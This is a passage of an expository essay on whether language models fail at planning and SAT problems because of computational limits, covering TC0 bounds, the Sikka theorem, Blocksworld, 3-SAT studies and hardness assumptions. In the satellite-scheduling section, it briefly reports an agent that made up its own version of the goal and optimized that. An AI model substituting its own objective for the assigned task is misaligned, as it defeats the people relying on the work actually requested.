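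Peng and colleagues' theorem does not go far toward explaining the multiplication results, although they thought it did. They treated multiplication as an example of working out the output of a circuit, which is very probably outside TC0 when the circuit can be anything. But multiplication, which needs only one particular kind of circuit, is in TC0. People often make the same mistake about planning when they apply a theorem about all domains to Blocksworld.

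Dziri's team then trained GPT-3 on 1.8 million multiplication examples. It did very well on similar problems, but when asked to multiply a four-digit number by a three-digit number, a combination missing from its training, it succeeded only 2 percent of the time. The network had evidently not learned a general method, although a transformer can express one. Changing how a model represents numbers can help with this kind of problem. Quanta Magazine describes a model that Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained to add numbers of up to 20 digits. When they gave it extra information about the position of each digit, it added 100-digit numbers with 98 percent accuracy, compared with about 3 percent without it.

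Reasoning models now avoid many failures of this type because they can write down intermediate results. For example, DeepSeek-R1 got much further than DeepSeek-V3 in the running-total test by Sinha and colleagues. Adding a list of numbers is in TC0, so even DeepSeek-V3's failure probably came from its training rather than from a limit of its architecture.

Quanta Magazine concludes that one can always find tasks too complex for a given system. This is true of any machine with a fixed amount of time and memory, such as a laptop, not only of transformers.

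### Constant time per token

Kambhampati (2024) made a simpler argument from the way language models run. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, he described what they do as "universal approximate retrieval", meaning that they reconstruct likely answers from their training text. Principled reasoning often requires a computationally hard search, and he saw nothing in the training or use of language models to suggest that they could perform one.

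In his tutorial slides *Can LLMs Reason & Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) connects this to running time. A language model takes constant time per token, so it answers an undecidable question, which no algorithm can settle in every case, as quickly as a trivial one. A system that was actually solving the problems would take longer on harder ones. Kambhampati concludes that the model must be guessing, and adds that asking it to "pause" would change nothing.

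The argument works for a model that answers immediately, and it resembles the TC0 result. But a reasoning model can spend more time on a harder question by writing more tokens, even if each token takes constant time. Kambhampati and his colleagues took account of this a year later in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025). The paper describes methods that get a model to do more work than giving its most likely direct answer, and credits reasoning models with progress on planning tasks that older models couldn't solve.

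Even output that contains no reasoning can help a model a little. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes an experiment in which strings of dots worked as a substitute for written reasoning. The dots give the network more positions at which to compute in parallel, but they do not pass results from one step to the next, so in theory the model stays inside TC0.

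The same article reports that Kambhampati's lab replaced a model's correct reasoning traces with wrong or irrelevant ones, and the model's performance on a formal reasoning task did not get worse. The readable content of reasoning tokens may therefore differ from the computation the model performs. This is a good reason not to trust the written reasoning as an explanation, but the tokens still allow the same amount of computation.

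### Sikka and Sikka's theorem

*Hallucination Stations*, a 2025 paper by Varin Sikka and his father Vishal, turns the argument about constant time into a theorem. It attracted wide attention in January 2026, after Wired featured it. Vishal Sikka, a former technology chief of the software company SAP, said of language models that there is "no way they can be reliable", Futurism reported. Financial Express' *The ceiling problem* was still repeating the argument in mid-2026, and described a ceiling that better engineering can raise but never remove.

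Based on how much computation attention requires, Sikka and Sikka estimate that a language model performs about N² · d operations on a prompt of N tokens, each represented by d numbers, whatever the prompt asks. They claim as a theorem that if the prompt contains a task of complexity n³ or higher, where n is smaller than N, a language model or an agent built on one will "unavoidably hallucinate" in its response.

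The proof relies on the time hierarchy theorem, which Hartmanis and Stearns published in 1965. The theorem shows that computers can solve more problems if they have sufficiently more time. For instance, some problems have an algorithm that takes n³ steps but none that takes n². Sikka and Sikka conclude that a language model cannot perform any task requiring more than N² · d operations.

#### One token and a whole answer

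This conclusion rests on confusing the computation for one token with the computation for a whole answer. Each additional token requires another pass through the model, so the number of operations for a given prompt is not fixed. Commenting on Sikka and Sikka on the forum Lobsters, the user hwayne compared the argument to claiming that a processor cannot sort a list because it does only a constant amount of work per clock cycle.

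Their own measurement shows how large the error is. They measured 109 billion operations for Llama-3.2-3B on a 17-token input, or about 6.4 billion per token, but this covers only reading the prompt and choosing the first token of the answer. Writing 65,536 tokens in response to the same prompt would take at least 420 trillion operations, almost 4,000 times as many.

The measurement also contradicts the theorem for short prompts. In a 17-token prompt, n is at most 16, so a task that takes n³ operations takes at most 4,096. The theorem implies that the model must fail for lack of computation, yet the model performs 27 million times that many operations before it writes a word. It may still get the answer wrong, but for some other reason. For this model, n³ exceeds the number of operations in a single pass only when n is above 80,000.

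A single pass does most of its 109 billion operations in parallel, so a task with far fewer steps can be out of reach if those steps must be done in sequence. The number of operations is therefore the wrong measure of what a single pass can do. The TC0 bound describes this limit, which reasoning tokens remove.

Sikka and Sikka discuss reasoning models in one paragraph near the end of their paper. They write that "intuitively" they do not expect reasoning to help, for two reasons. The first is that each step still has the same limited complexity. Here they again confuse a token with an answer. The second is that models have far too few reasoning tokens for many complex tasks. This is a fair practical point, since a model that needs one token for each of n³ steps can only reach n = 40 with 64,000 tokens. But developers can change the token budget, and the theorem does not cover it.

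They also cite the Apple study as evidence that reasoning collapses on exponential problems, but the models it tested already failed on Tower of Hanoi puzzles with fairly short solutions.

The paper concedes that several language models working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities". But if two models can get past the limit by reading each other's text, one model can get past it by reading its own.

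#### Running times and lower bounds

Sikka and Sikka's theorem has a second fault, which would remain even if a model could write only one token. They assume that no algorithm for a problem can be faster than the familiar one. The time hierarchy theorem proves that some problems need n³ steps, but its proof uses artificial problems, designed so that every faster program gets them wrong. It does not show that any of the paper's examples need that many steps.

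The schoolbook method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ steps. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81 steps, and later methods are faster still. The Floyd–Warshall algorithm, which finds the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network of n points, also takes about n³ steps. In 1976, Michael Fredman published an algorithm that is slightly faster for large enough networks.

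Sikka and Sikka also consider listing every string of k tokens from a vocabulary of n. There are nᵏ such strings, so writing the list takes time exponential in k. They make the same claim about counting the strings, but the count can be calculated without listing them. For a vocabulary of two tokens and a length of 20, it is 2²⁰, or 1,048,576.

Their most ambitious claim is that agents cannot check each other's work, since checking is often harder than the task itself. Their example is a proposed shortest route through a number of cities, which they require the checker to compare with every other route. For 20 cities there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes. An algorithm published in 1962 by Michael Held and Richard Karp avoids this comparison by building up the best partial routes, and needs roughly 420 million steps. Proving that a route is the shortest is still hard in general, because the number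 of steps grows exponentially with the number of cities, but it is hard for every computer. Many checks, such as replaying a plan to see whether it reaches the goal, are much easier than the tasks themselves.

#### Adding other components

Vishal Sikka told Wired that a pure language model has an inherent limitation, but that "you can build components around LLMs that overcome those limitations". The *Ceiling problem* article likewise recommends combining language models with formal verification and ordinary software. A limit that a tool can remove is not a computational barrier, and many of the AI agents that the press declared impossible already have such tools.

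### What training finds

The theorem about P shows that suitable values for a transformer's internal numbers exist, but not that training will find them. Haotian Ye, who worked on an early proof that reasoning steps add computational power, told Quanta Magazine that his result does not mean that real models will solve the harder problems. When GPT-3 scored 2 percent on a new kind of multiplication, training had failed to find a method that the architecture allows.

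Theory about training is less developed, but *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* gives conditions under which training produces step-by-step reasoning that also works on problems longer than the training examples. Kolaitis and Sengupta consider it a central challenge to connect results about what transformers can express with the behavior of trained models.

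Trained models do not seem to follow textbook algorithms one step per token. *LLM Complexity* (2026) finds that a problem's worst-case running time alone does not predict how many tokens a model uses on it. It proposes measuring difficulty by how accuracy rises as the token budget grows. Such a curve describes one particular model and may look quite different for its successor.

Speed and reliability remain as objections. *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026) compared language models with ordinary programs on tasks involving formal languages, such as following the rules of an automaton. The models were tens of thousands to more than 350,000 times slower. They also succeeded less often on tasks that took the programs longer, and their long answers were wrong more often than their short ones. The paper interprets these results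 as a fundamental deficit in reasoning that longer reasoning is unlikely to overcome. But models write more on harder problems and also fail them more often, so long answers would be wrong more often even if every extra token helped. Testing whether longer reasoning helps requires varying the token budget on the same problem. The difference in speed is a better objection, because it is a reason for a language model to run a short program, when one exists for the task, instead of imitating it token by token.

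## Where do models fail because the problem itself is hard?

If P differs from NP, language models should fail on some planning problems because the problems themselves are hard. To find such failures, we need to know how they would differ from failures caused by losing count, unfamiliar names or slips in long answers.

### Signs of a failure caused by hardness

If models fail because a problem is hard, their failure rate should rise with the amount of search the problem needs, not just with the length of its solution. The Tower of Hanoi with ten disks has a long solution but needs no search, while a FreeCell deal can have a short solution that is very hard to find. The best experiments vary the amount of search while keeping the solution length the same.

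The failures should also persist when something other than the underlying problem changes. Changing the names in the problem should make no difference, and better training should let models solve only slightly larger problems, because the search grows so quickly with problem size.

Finally, if the problem itself is hard, specialized solvers with similar time and memory should also fail on it. One solver's failure doesn't show that the problem is hard, since it may come from that solver's method, as LAMA's did in Spanner.

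Of the eight domains Corrêa and colleagues used, Sokoban comes closest to meeting these conditions, since it was difficult for every system. But Scorpion Maidu did better than GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the scores don't measure how much search each puzzle needed.

### Gemini's shortest plans in Blocksworld

Finding a shortest plan is the NP-hard part of Blocksworld, so a model that does it for hundreds of blocks may seem to have overcome a computational limit. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) reports such a result from Google DeepMind.

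Their main set has 43 problems with 4 to 207 towers, each five to eight blocks high. Every tower contains one goal block, and the goal is to stack all the goal blocks in a given order. The other blocks can end up anywhere. The prompt gave the rules and the problem in PDDL, with the facts in scrambled order, and one solved example.

Gemini 3 Pro found a shortest plan, with 766 actions, for a problem with 104 goal blocks. LAMA solved only the five smallest problems, which have up to 24 goal blocks, and three of its plans were longer than necessary. A\* search with the LM-Cut heuristic always returns a shortest plan if it finishes, but it didn't finish on any of the 43 problems.

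However, these problems leave out what makes shortest plans hard to find. In one example from a related set, block b3 has seven blocks on top of it, b16 has three, and the goal is to have b3 on b16. Each of the ten covering blocks has to move, and putting one on the table takes two actions. Moving b3 takes two more, which makes 22. In general, if g is the number of goal blocks and c is the number of blocks on top of them, the shortest plan has

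2c + 2(g − 1) actions.

The lowest goal block stays where it is, and every other block in the formula moves exactly once. A block needs an extra stop on the table only when there is a deadlock, which requires one block with a fixed destination to lie underneath another. Here each tower has only one such block, so the smallest number of extra stops, the hard part of Gupta and Nau's formula, is always zero. A short program could write a shortest plan for any problem in the set by clearing each goal block in turn and adding it to the new tower.

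The planners' failures don't show that these problems are hard either. Bohnet and colleagues stopped each planner after 60 seconds, whereas Corrêa and colleagues allowed half an hour. LAMA and A\* are also general planners with no built-in knowledge of towers. They usually begin by listing every possible action, and there are about 720,000 with 600 blocks. A program written for Blocksworld avoids this work, and Slaney and Thiébaux's program can find shortest plans even when there are deadlocks.

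Gemini still chose an efficient method and followed it for hundreds of actions. It also did nearly as well when the researchers disguised Blocksworld as a graph-rewriting task. On 33 problems that grew in every dimension at once, it solved 16 in the usual form and 14 in the disguised form.

Its failures look like mistakes in carrying out that method. In another set, the model had to get one block out of a tower up to about 1,000 blocks high. It solved 13 of 48 problems, each with the fewest possible actions. Many of its invalid plans also had the right number of actions, which suggests that it had the right method but got at least one step wrong. On the largest problems it sometimes failed completely, as when it wrote 16 actions for a problem that needs 1,614.

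### Two goal blocks in each tower

Bohnet and colleagues then put two goal blocks in each tower, so that the model could no longer deal with one tower at a time. They report that Gemini's success rate stayed at about 58 percent. Their detailed results give lower figures, with valid plans for 14 of the 43 original problems (33 percent) and 18 of the 50 new ones (36 percent). Either way, the rate hardly changed, but Gemini found a shortest plan for only 10 percent of the new problems, compared with 21 percent of the original ones. Its valid plans were typically about 25 to 35 percent longer than necessary.

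These problems also have a simple formula, so they don't yet show the effects of NP-hardness. If c is now the number of blocks on top of the lower goal blocks, and there are N towers, the shortest plan has 2c + 2N actions. While clearing the blocks above a tower's lower goal block, the planner can put the upper goal block straight onto the new stack. Each block again moves only once, so there are still no deadlocks. Bohnet and colleagues think the model had learned an efficient method for the first arrangement and fell back on a less efficient one for the second.

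LAMA's results support this. For the problems with 8 and 10 towers, LAMA found shortest plans of 84 and 106 actions, while Gemini used 110 and 132. Gemini did better on larger problems. With 12 towers, LAMA's plan had 260 actions and Gemini's had 182, though 152 would have been enough. LAMA solved no problem with more than 20 towers, but Gemini found a shortest plan for one with 72.

To test the NP-hard part of Blocksworld, the problems would need many deadlocks that share blocks. Neither set has any.

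### Inferring tractability from success

The number of possible arrangements of the towers grows exponentially, but one simple rule gives every move, so a planner only has to consider every arrangement if it misses the rule. Bohnet and colleagues suggest that an internal map of the towers may let the model succeed by "effectively bypassing exponential combinatorial complexity", but solving these problems never required dealing with that complexity.

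People make the reverse mistake when they blame NP-hardness for GPT-4's failures with five blocks. Both mistakes apply a result about all instances of a problem to a particular set without checking whether that set contains hard ones. A problem can be intractable even if a model scores perfectly on a benchmark of it, because a worst-case theorem allows any number of easy instances.

*ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) tests models on eight kinds of question about planning problems from 13 domains. One asks for an action that brings the goal a step closer. Anyone who could always answer it could build a shortest plan one action at a time, so in general it is at least as hard as optimal planning. Two others are easier. One asks for all the actions that are possible now, which a program can find by checking each action's conditions. The other gives a sequence of actions and asks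 for the first one that cannot be carried out, which a program can find in a single pass through the sequence.

OpenAI's o1-preview correctly answered 80 percent of the questions about the next useful action, 44 percent of those about possible actions, and 26 percent of those about the first impossible action. It scored lowest on the last two tasks, which are the computationally easy ones. Strict grading explains some of this, because a list of possible actions had to be complete and contain no errors. With partial credit, the score on that task rises from 44 to 57 percent. The high score on the next action doesn't mean that the model can plan optimally in general. The researchers used problems that existing planners can solve, because they needed to know the right answers, and a model can often guess a good next action without knowing the rest of the plan.

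### Random 3-SAT near its hardest point

Researchers can easily construct planning problems in which the search itself is hard. *The FF Planning System* (2011), which describes a classical planner from around 2000, constructs them from 3-SAT, the standard example of an NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula has true-or-false variables and a list of clauses. Each clause specifies a value for each of three variables, and it holds if at least one of them has the specified value. The task is to find values that make every clause hold, or to determine that none exist.

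In the planning version, actions give values to variables and the goal is to make all the clauses hold, so finding any plan is NP-hard. FF was very fast on the usual benchmarks, but it struggled on problems made from random formulas with up to 30 variables. It measured progress by counting the variables that still needed values, and ignored how the choices affected one another. The paper attributes FF's speed on the benchmarks to their simplicity.

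Random 3-SAT is useful for testing the effect of search difficulty because the ratio of clauses to variables largely controls how much search a formula of a given size needs. When the ratio is low, most formulas have many solutions and a solver soon finds one. When it is high, contradictions appear after a few choices, so a solver can soon prove that there is no solution. Solvers need by far the most search at a ratio of about 4.27, where roughly half of all large random formulas have a solution. If models fail because the search is hard, their accuracy should be lowest near this ratio.

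Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025), in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, found such a dip. They turned about 5,000 formulas into puzzles about ordering food for a group. Jay, for instance, is content if the order includes nachos, includes ratatouille or leaves out pie. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 did well on easy formulas, but their accuracy fell to around 10 percent in the hard region.

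So the models failed more often where the search was harder. But the formulas had at most 10 variables, and a computer can try all 1,024 true-or-false assignments almost instantly. Better training also reduced the failures. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, did better in the hard region than the other models did in the easy ones.

The other models also did better on formulas with more solutions, which suggests that they were partly guessing. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy did not depend on the number of solutions. Its written reasoning showed it trying values, finding conflicts and backtracking. When it failed, it had often stopped the search too early, overlooked a clause, or failed to account for a choice it had undone. It was nearly perfect on 2-SAT, the version of the problem with two variables per clause, which a program can solve in polynomial time.

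*Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5, on larger formulas and found no dip. With 75 variables, most models were accurate at low ratios and almost always wrong at high ones, even though high-ratio formulas are easier again for solvers. These models called nearly every formula solvable. A model that always gives this answer is correct below the threshold and wrong above it, so its accuracy drops sharply near 4.27 even though it does no search. A drop at the threshold is therefore weak evidence that models fail because the problem is hard, unless accuracy recovers at higher ratios.

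To remove this effect, Zhang and colleagues made pairs of formulas that differ by a single small edit, such as one changed variable or one missing clause. Exactly one formula in each pair has a solution, and a model gets credit only if it judges both correctly. Random guessing would get a quarter of the pairs right. GPT-5 got 79 percent right with 25 variables but 35 percent with 50 variables, where about four in five runs timed out. On 2-SAT, it still did well with 50 variables.

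This test comes closest in this section to showing a decline caused by hardness. GPT-5 did much worse on the version that needs more search, even though the task and format were the same. Length may explain part of the difference. The threshold for 2-SAT is only one clause per variable, so its formulas can be much shorter.

Specialized solvers can handle even these formulas. Zhang and colleagues used one, MiniSat, to label all of theirs, including some with 140 variables. The growth of the search may well explain why GPT-5 ran out of time when it had to write out each step, but an ordinary computer can do the same search easily. No known method avoids exponential growth near the threshold, so solvers also fail on large enough formulas, but the formulas in these tests are far smaller than that.

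### Formulas of similar size that need different amounts of search

Larger formulas are both longer and harder to search, so the effects of length and search difficulty are hard to separate. *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (Verma, 2026) separated them using two families of formulas that look much alike and have similar numbers of variables and clauses.

Each formula describes a network of points joined by links. Every link has the value 0 or 1, and the formula specifies, for each point, whether the values of its links must add up to an odd or an even number. Adding up the totals for all the points counts each link twice, so the result must be even. If an odd number of points must have odd totals, the result would be odd, so no assignment works.

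All the formulas in both families are impossible to satisfy for this reason, but many SAT solvers cannot use the argument. They try values, run into conflicts and learn a new clause from each one. Proving impossibility this way takes few steps if the network is shaped like a ladder, but exponentially many if every part of it is well connected to the rest. With about 60 variables, the solver Glucose typically ran into 117 conflicts on the ladders and 5,550 on the well-connected networks.

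If language models failed for the same reason as the solver, they should do better on the ladders. Verma tested three models that had no reasoning training, giving them formulas with 12 to 30 variables and asking only whether a solution exists. Llama 3.3 did 20 percentage points better on the ladders, Mistral Large 3 did 17 points better, and Llama 4 did 32 points worse. The average difference across the three was less than 2 points. All three did very badly on random formulas with six clauses per variable, which were the easiest formulas without a solution for Glucose.

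Verma also renamed the variables and reordered the clauses in another family of impossible formulas. These changes don't affect how hard the formulas are to prove impossible, but Llama 3.3's accuracy fell from 100 to 7 percent. Llama 4 got almost all of them wrong both before and after the changes.

These results don't show that models are unaffected by hardness. The formulas were small, the models were not the strongest available, and a model can answer a yes-or-no question correctly by guessing. The experiment also measures difficulty for only one kind of solver. Another standard method solves these formulas in polynomial time, because they amount to systems of linear equations about odd and even numbers. So neither a solver's difficulty nor a language model's proves a computational barrier exists.

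### Reasoning tokens and search effort

If a reasoning model fails because the search is too large, we would expect it to write more tokens as the search grows, until it reaches its token limit. If it writes about the same amount however much search a problem needs, it is probably not doing the search at all.

The evidence from planning is mostly of the second kind. When Valmeekam and colleagues tested o1-preview on Blocksworld, the number of reasoning tokens it used did not rise with the number of states a search program would have to examine, though an apparent cap on the model's tokens may have hidden part of the relationship. On Mystery Blocksworld, token use did rise with the length of the shortest plan.

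Bohnet and colleagues found an even closer link to plan length. When Gemini 3 Pro succeeded, it used about 47 reasoning tokens per action in the shortest plan, across all their problem sets. This makes sense for a model that follows a known method step by step. A search through many alternatives would need far more tokens on some problems than on others whose shortest plans are the same length.

Research on mazes suggests that familiarity also affects how long a model reasons. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) compares the length of a model's reasoning with the number of operations that the search algorithm A\* needed for the same maze. On one type of maze, the correlation was only about 0.2, although the rank correlation was higher, at about 0.5. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) found that reasoning length matched difficulty on mazes similar to those in the training data, but not on less familiar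 types. The paper concludes that length mainly reflects how far a problem is from the training data.

Studies of other puzzles find a clearer connection between a problem's difficulty and how much a model writes. In *ZebraLogic* (2025), which uses logic puzzles like Einstein's riddle, o1 wrote more reasoning tokens as the number of possible answers grew. Hazra and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote more tokens near the 3-SAT threshold, where formulas are hardest for solvers. The 3-SAT result is better evidence because it helps separate difficulty from length. Logic puzzles with more possible answers usually also have longer descriptions, but the longest 3-SAT formulas are easier for solvers than those near the threshold.

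Verma compared token use on formulas of similar size. With a limit of about 16,000 tokens, the reasoning model Nemotron 3 Ultra typically wrote 9,998 tokens on the ladder networks and 8,385 on the well-connected ones, although the ladders are easier for solvers. With twice the limit and larger formulas, it wrote more on the well-connected networks, but the difference could have been due to chance. On the random formulas that the solver Glucose solved most easily, the model reached the 16,000-token limit every time it gave an answer.

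These results don't fit a single rule, and behavior may vary between models. But running out of tokens doesn't necessarily mean the problem is hard, since Nemotron ran out on formulas that a solver handles with a few dozen conflicts.

*Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models wrote more on harder puzzles but left the hardest mostly unsolved, and suggests that this points to fundamental limits that extra computation cannot overcome. Yet GPT-5 was the most accurate model at every level of difficulty and used its tokens most efficiently, while Kimi K2 wrote the most and did no better. Both models tried the same puzzles, so the difference between their scores must come from the models.

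### Scheduling satellites

Real space missions are hard to plan partly because resources are limited, time windows are tight and choices affect one another. Many of the scheduling problems involved are NP-hard in general. *AstroAgentBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can handle seven kinds of mission planning. In one, the agent chooses which of almost 2,000 observation tasks a group of satellites should carry out in 12 hours.

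The agents could write and run their own programs and had two hours on an eight-core computer for each problem. A separate program rejected plans that broke physical or other rules and scored the rest by how much of the mission they achieved. For each kind of task, the table compares the best of five agent systems with the best results from specialized solvers. Each score is an average over five problems.

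| Task | Best agent | Best specialized solver |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling Earth observations | 72.9 | 76.0 |
| Covering a region with images | 73.2 | 86.4 |
| Designing a relay network | 64.9 | 61.8 |
| Designing satellite orbits for frequent revisits | 76.5 | 71.0 |
| Scheduling communications (SatNet) | 69.5 | 61.6 |
| Selecting photographs (SPOT-5) | 61.9 | 60.9 |
| Taking stereo images | 68.9 | 96.1 |

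The best agents scored higher than the solvers on four tasks and lower on three. With only five problems per task, the smaller differences may be due to chance, but the gap in stereo imaging is large.

That gap can't be a computational barrier, because a barrier would also stop the specialized solver. Wang and colleagues found that many of the agents had misunderstood the task. A stereo image needs two suitable photographs of the same place from different angles. The agent built on Kimi K2.6 submitted plans that broke no rules, but its photographs often did not form usable pairs, and it scored 0.3. Another agent, built on Claude Opus 4.6, sometimes made up its own version of the goal and optimized that. The instructions were also ambiguous about which direction counted as positive for one camera angle.

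Other agents understood the task but searched badly, wrote unreliable programs or stopped as soon as they had a valid plan. Extra written guidance about a task sometimes helped by supplying a step the agent had been missing.

The solvers' scores are the best results Wang and colleagues had for comparison, but they are not proven maximums. An agent can beat them with a plan that is still far from the best possible, so the agents' four wins are not evidence that these problems are easy.

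## How permanent are the hardness results themselves?

Many scheduling problems are NP-hard, but this rules out a fast general method only if P differs from NP. Most hardness results about planning depend on an assumption of this kind. If that assumption is disproved, the result may no longer hold, even though its proof contains no mistake. In October and November 2026, AI models disproved three assumptions that complexity theorists had relied on for decades and proved two other conjectures. Whether this affects a given planning result depends on which assumption, if any, the result needs.

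### Conditional hardness

Bylander proved that general planning without variables is PSPACE-complete, so it is intractable only if P ≠ PSPACE. This is a safer assumption than P ≠ NP because NP lies inside PSPACE. If P ≠ NP, then P ≠ PSPACE, but the reverse does not follow. A polynomial-time algorithm for finding shortest plans in Blocksworld would prove that P = NP, but general planning could still be intractable.

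Theorists have proved that some problems solvable in exponential time lie outside P. PSPACE sits between these two classes, so it must differ from at least one of them, but nobody has proved which. Röger and Keller (2018) explain in their lecture slides on planning that breadth-first search solves a planning problem in time polynomial in the number of states, but there are exponentially many states. Nobody knows whether a cleverer algorithm can always get the answer without examining so many.

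### Hardness without assumptions

Theorists have already proved outright that planning is intractable when problems are described with variables, as in the action "move x from y to z", where each letter can stand for any object. In Blocksworld, no fact involves more than two blocks, so 100 blocks give only about 10,000 facts of the form "x is on y". Other problems can have facts that relate many objects at once. With 100 objects, a single type of fact with ten variables stands for 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, facts. A short description can therefore define a problem in which even one state is too long to write down.

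In the 1990s, Kutluhan Erol, Dana Nau and V. S. Subrahmanian proved that deciding whether such a problem has a plan is EXPSPACE-complete. EXPSPACE is the class of problems that some algorithm can solve with an exponential amount of memory. Their result applies to descriptions without function symbols. Function symbols form expressions such as "the successor of x", which can name infinitely many objects. If a description may use them, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a plan exists.

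The proof of intractability combines this result with the space hierarchy theorem, the counterpart for memory of the time hierarchy theorem that Sikka and Sikka used. It has three steps:

1. Some problem can be solved with exponential memory but not with polynomial memory. To construct one, theorists define a program that reads the text of any other program, runs it on that same text within a fixed exponential allowance of memory, and gives the opposite answer. Every program that uses only polynomial memory then disagrees with it somewhere.
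2. Because planning with variables is EXPSPACE-complete, a computer can quickly translate this artificial problem into planning problems.
3. A polynomial-time planner would therefore solve the artificial problem in polynomial time. A program cannot fill more memory than it has time to write, so it would also need only polynomial memory, which contradicts the first step.

No future discovery about P and NP can overturn this theorem, but it covers all possible domains, including ones whose facts relate dozens of objects at once. If the types of action are fixed, as they are in Blocksworld and Logistics, the number of facts grows only polynomially with the number of objects, and the problem drops to PSPACE. So the unconditional theorem does not apply to any of the domains on which researchers have tested language models.

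Exponentially long plans set another limit that doesn't depend on any assumption. A computer printing a billion moves per second would take about 585 years to print the solution to the 64-disk Tower of Hanoi, although a few lines can describe the plan. Bäckström and Jonsson, in *Limits for Compact Representations of Plans*, note that several restricted kinds of planning always allow such short descriptions, even for exponentially long plans, but they prove that this isn't true of planning in general.

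### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

P ≠ NP implies only that NP-complete problems take more than polynomial time. An algorithm could still solve them in n to the power of log n steps, which is more than polynomial but far less than exponential. Theorists needed stronger assumptions to get sharper results, and the one they used most was about 3-SAT.

A computer can solve a 3-SAT formula with n variables by trying all 2ⁿ assignments. Better algorithms have reduced this to about 1.31ⁿ steps, which for 100 variables means roughly 5 × 10¹¹ steps instead of 10³⁰. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, implies that such improvements cannot bring the base of the exponential arbitrarily close to 1. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) defines ETH as the claim that, for some constant c > 0, no deterministic algorithm solves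 3-SAT in 2ᶜⁿ steps, even if allowed a polynomial factor more.

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that a model had disproved the hypothesis. According to Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm on October 16, without human input, while writing 14 million tokens. Both companies also published proofs in the proof assistant Lean. As Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) explain in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, both algorithms count the assignments that satisfy a formula in

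2^O(n log log n / √log n)

steps. The notation 2^o(n) in Anthropic's title means that the exponent becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of n as n grows. Here it does so extremely slowly. Suppose that the constant hidden by the O were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2. With 65,536 variables, the exponent would still be n, the same as for trying every assignment. It would fall to half of n only at 2²⁵⁶ variables, which is about 10⁷⁷.

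The actual constants are much worse. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reports Anthropic's estimate that its algorithm is faster than brute force only beyond 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, compared the algorithm's proved running time with those of the best earlier algorithms. For formulas with as many clauses as variables, the new algorithm becomes faster at about 2³³⁸⁵⁸ clauses, or 10¹⁰¹⁹². His improvements lowered this crossover to about 2⁴²⁰, or 10¹²⁶, which is still far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For 3-SAT formulas in general, he estimates that the crossover after these improvements is at 2^(8.6 billion) variables.

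Majdoddin also proved that better constants won't make this approach usable. In his model of the running time, no algorithm in a class that includes Anthropic's can gain anything on general 3-SAT with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, so a usable algorithm would need a different construction.

Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports Anthropic's estimate that more than 800 papers assumed the hypothesis. But Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist at MIT, had doubted it publicly for years and told AFP that he felt vindicated, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*.

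### Planning bounds that used the hypothesis

According to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*, Peter Jonsson, who co-wrote the work on compact plans, told WIRED that much of his research could be affected. Some of that research is about planning. In *Time and Space Bounds for Planning*, he and Bäckström asked how fast the running time must grow with v, the number of yes-or-no facts in a problem. They found that planners can solve most kinds of problem in little more than 2ᵛ steps, and then looked for proofs that no algorithm can do much better.

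Most of these proofs translate 3-SAT into planning. A formula with n variables and m clauses becomes a planning problem with v facts, where v is at most a fixed multiple of n + m. A planner that took only 2^o(v) steps could then solve 3-SAT in 2^o(n) steps, which ETH rules out. Bäckström and Jonsson used this argument for almost all the restricted kinds of planning that Bylander and others had proved NP-hard. In one case they relied on a conjecture about the set cover problem.

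Their paper also contains bounds with other assumptions, and reports an earlier one by Meysam Aghighi and colleagues:

| Bound for planning with v facts | Original assumption | Status after October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General planning takes more than 2^(vᶜ) steps, for every c below 1 | ETH | Holds under an older, weaker hypothesis |
| NP-hard restricted kinds of planning take more than 2^o(v) steps | ETH, with one exception | No longer supported by ETH; the older hypothesis gives a slightly weaker bound |
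| Planning with actions that change one fact each takes more than 2^((1 − ε)v) steps, for every ε > 0 | Strong ETH | Needs a version of Strong ETH that is still open |
| Finding shortest plans much faster than 2^(v/2) steps would give a faster way to color graphs | None | Still true |

Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed the older hypothesis, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, in 1990. Brunner and colleagues proved it equivalent to the claim that 3-SAT takes more than 2^(n^(1 − ε)) steps for every ε > 0. It rules out an algorithm that takes 2^(n^0.99) steps but allows the new algorithms, because n/√log n eventually exceeds n^0.99. Brunner and colleagues also proved a general rule for converting bounds based on ETH into slightly weaker bounds based on this hypothesis. Planning is not among their examples, but Bäckström and Jonsson's translation has the property the rule requires. For v = 1,000,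 the exponent goes from being proportional to 1,000 to being proportional to about 933, so the planning problems remain about as hard.

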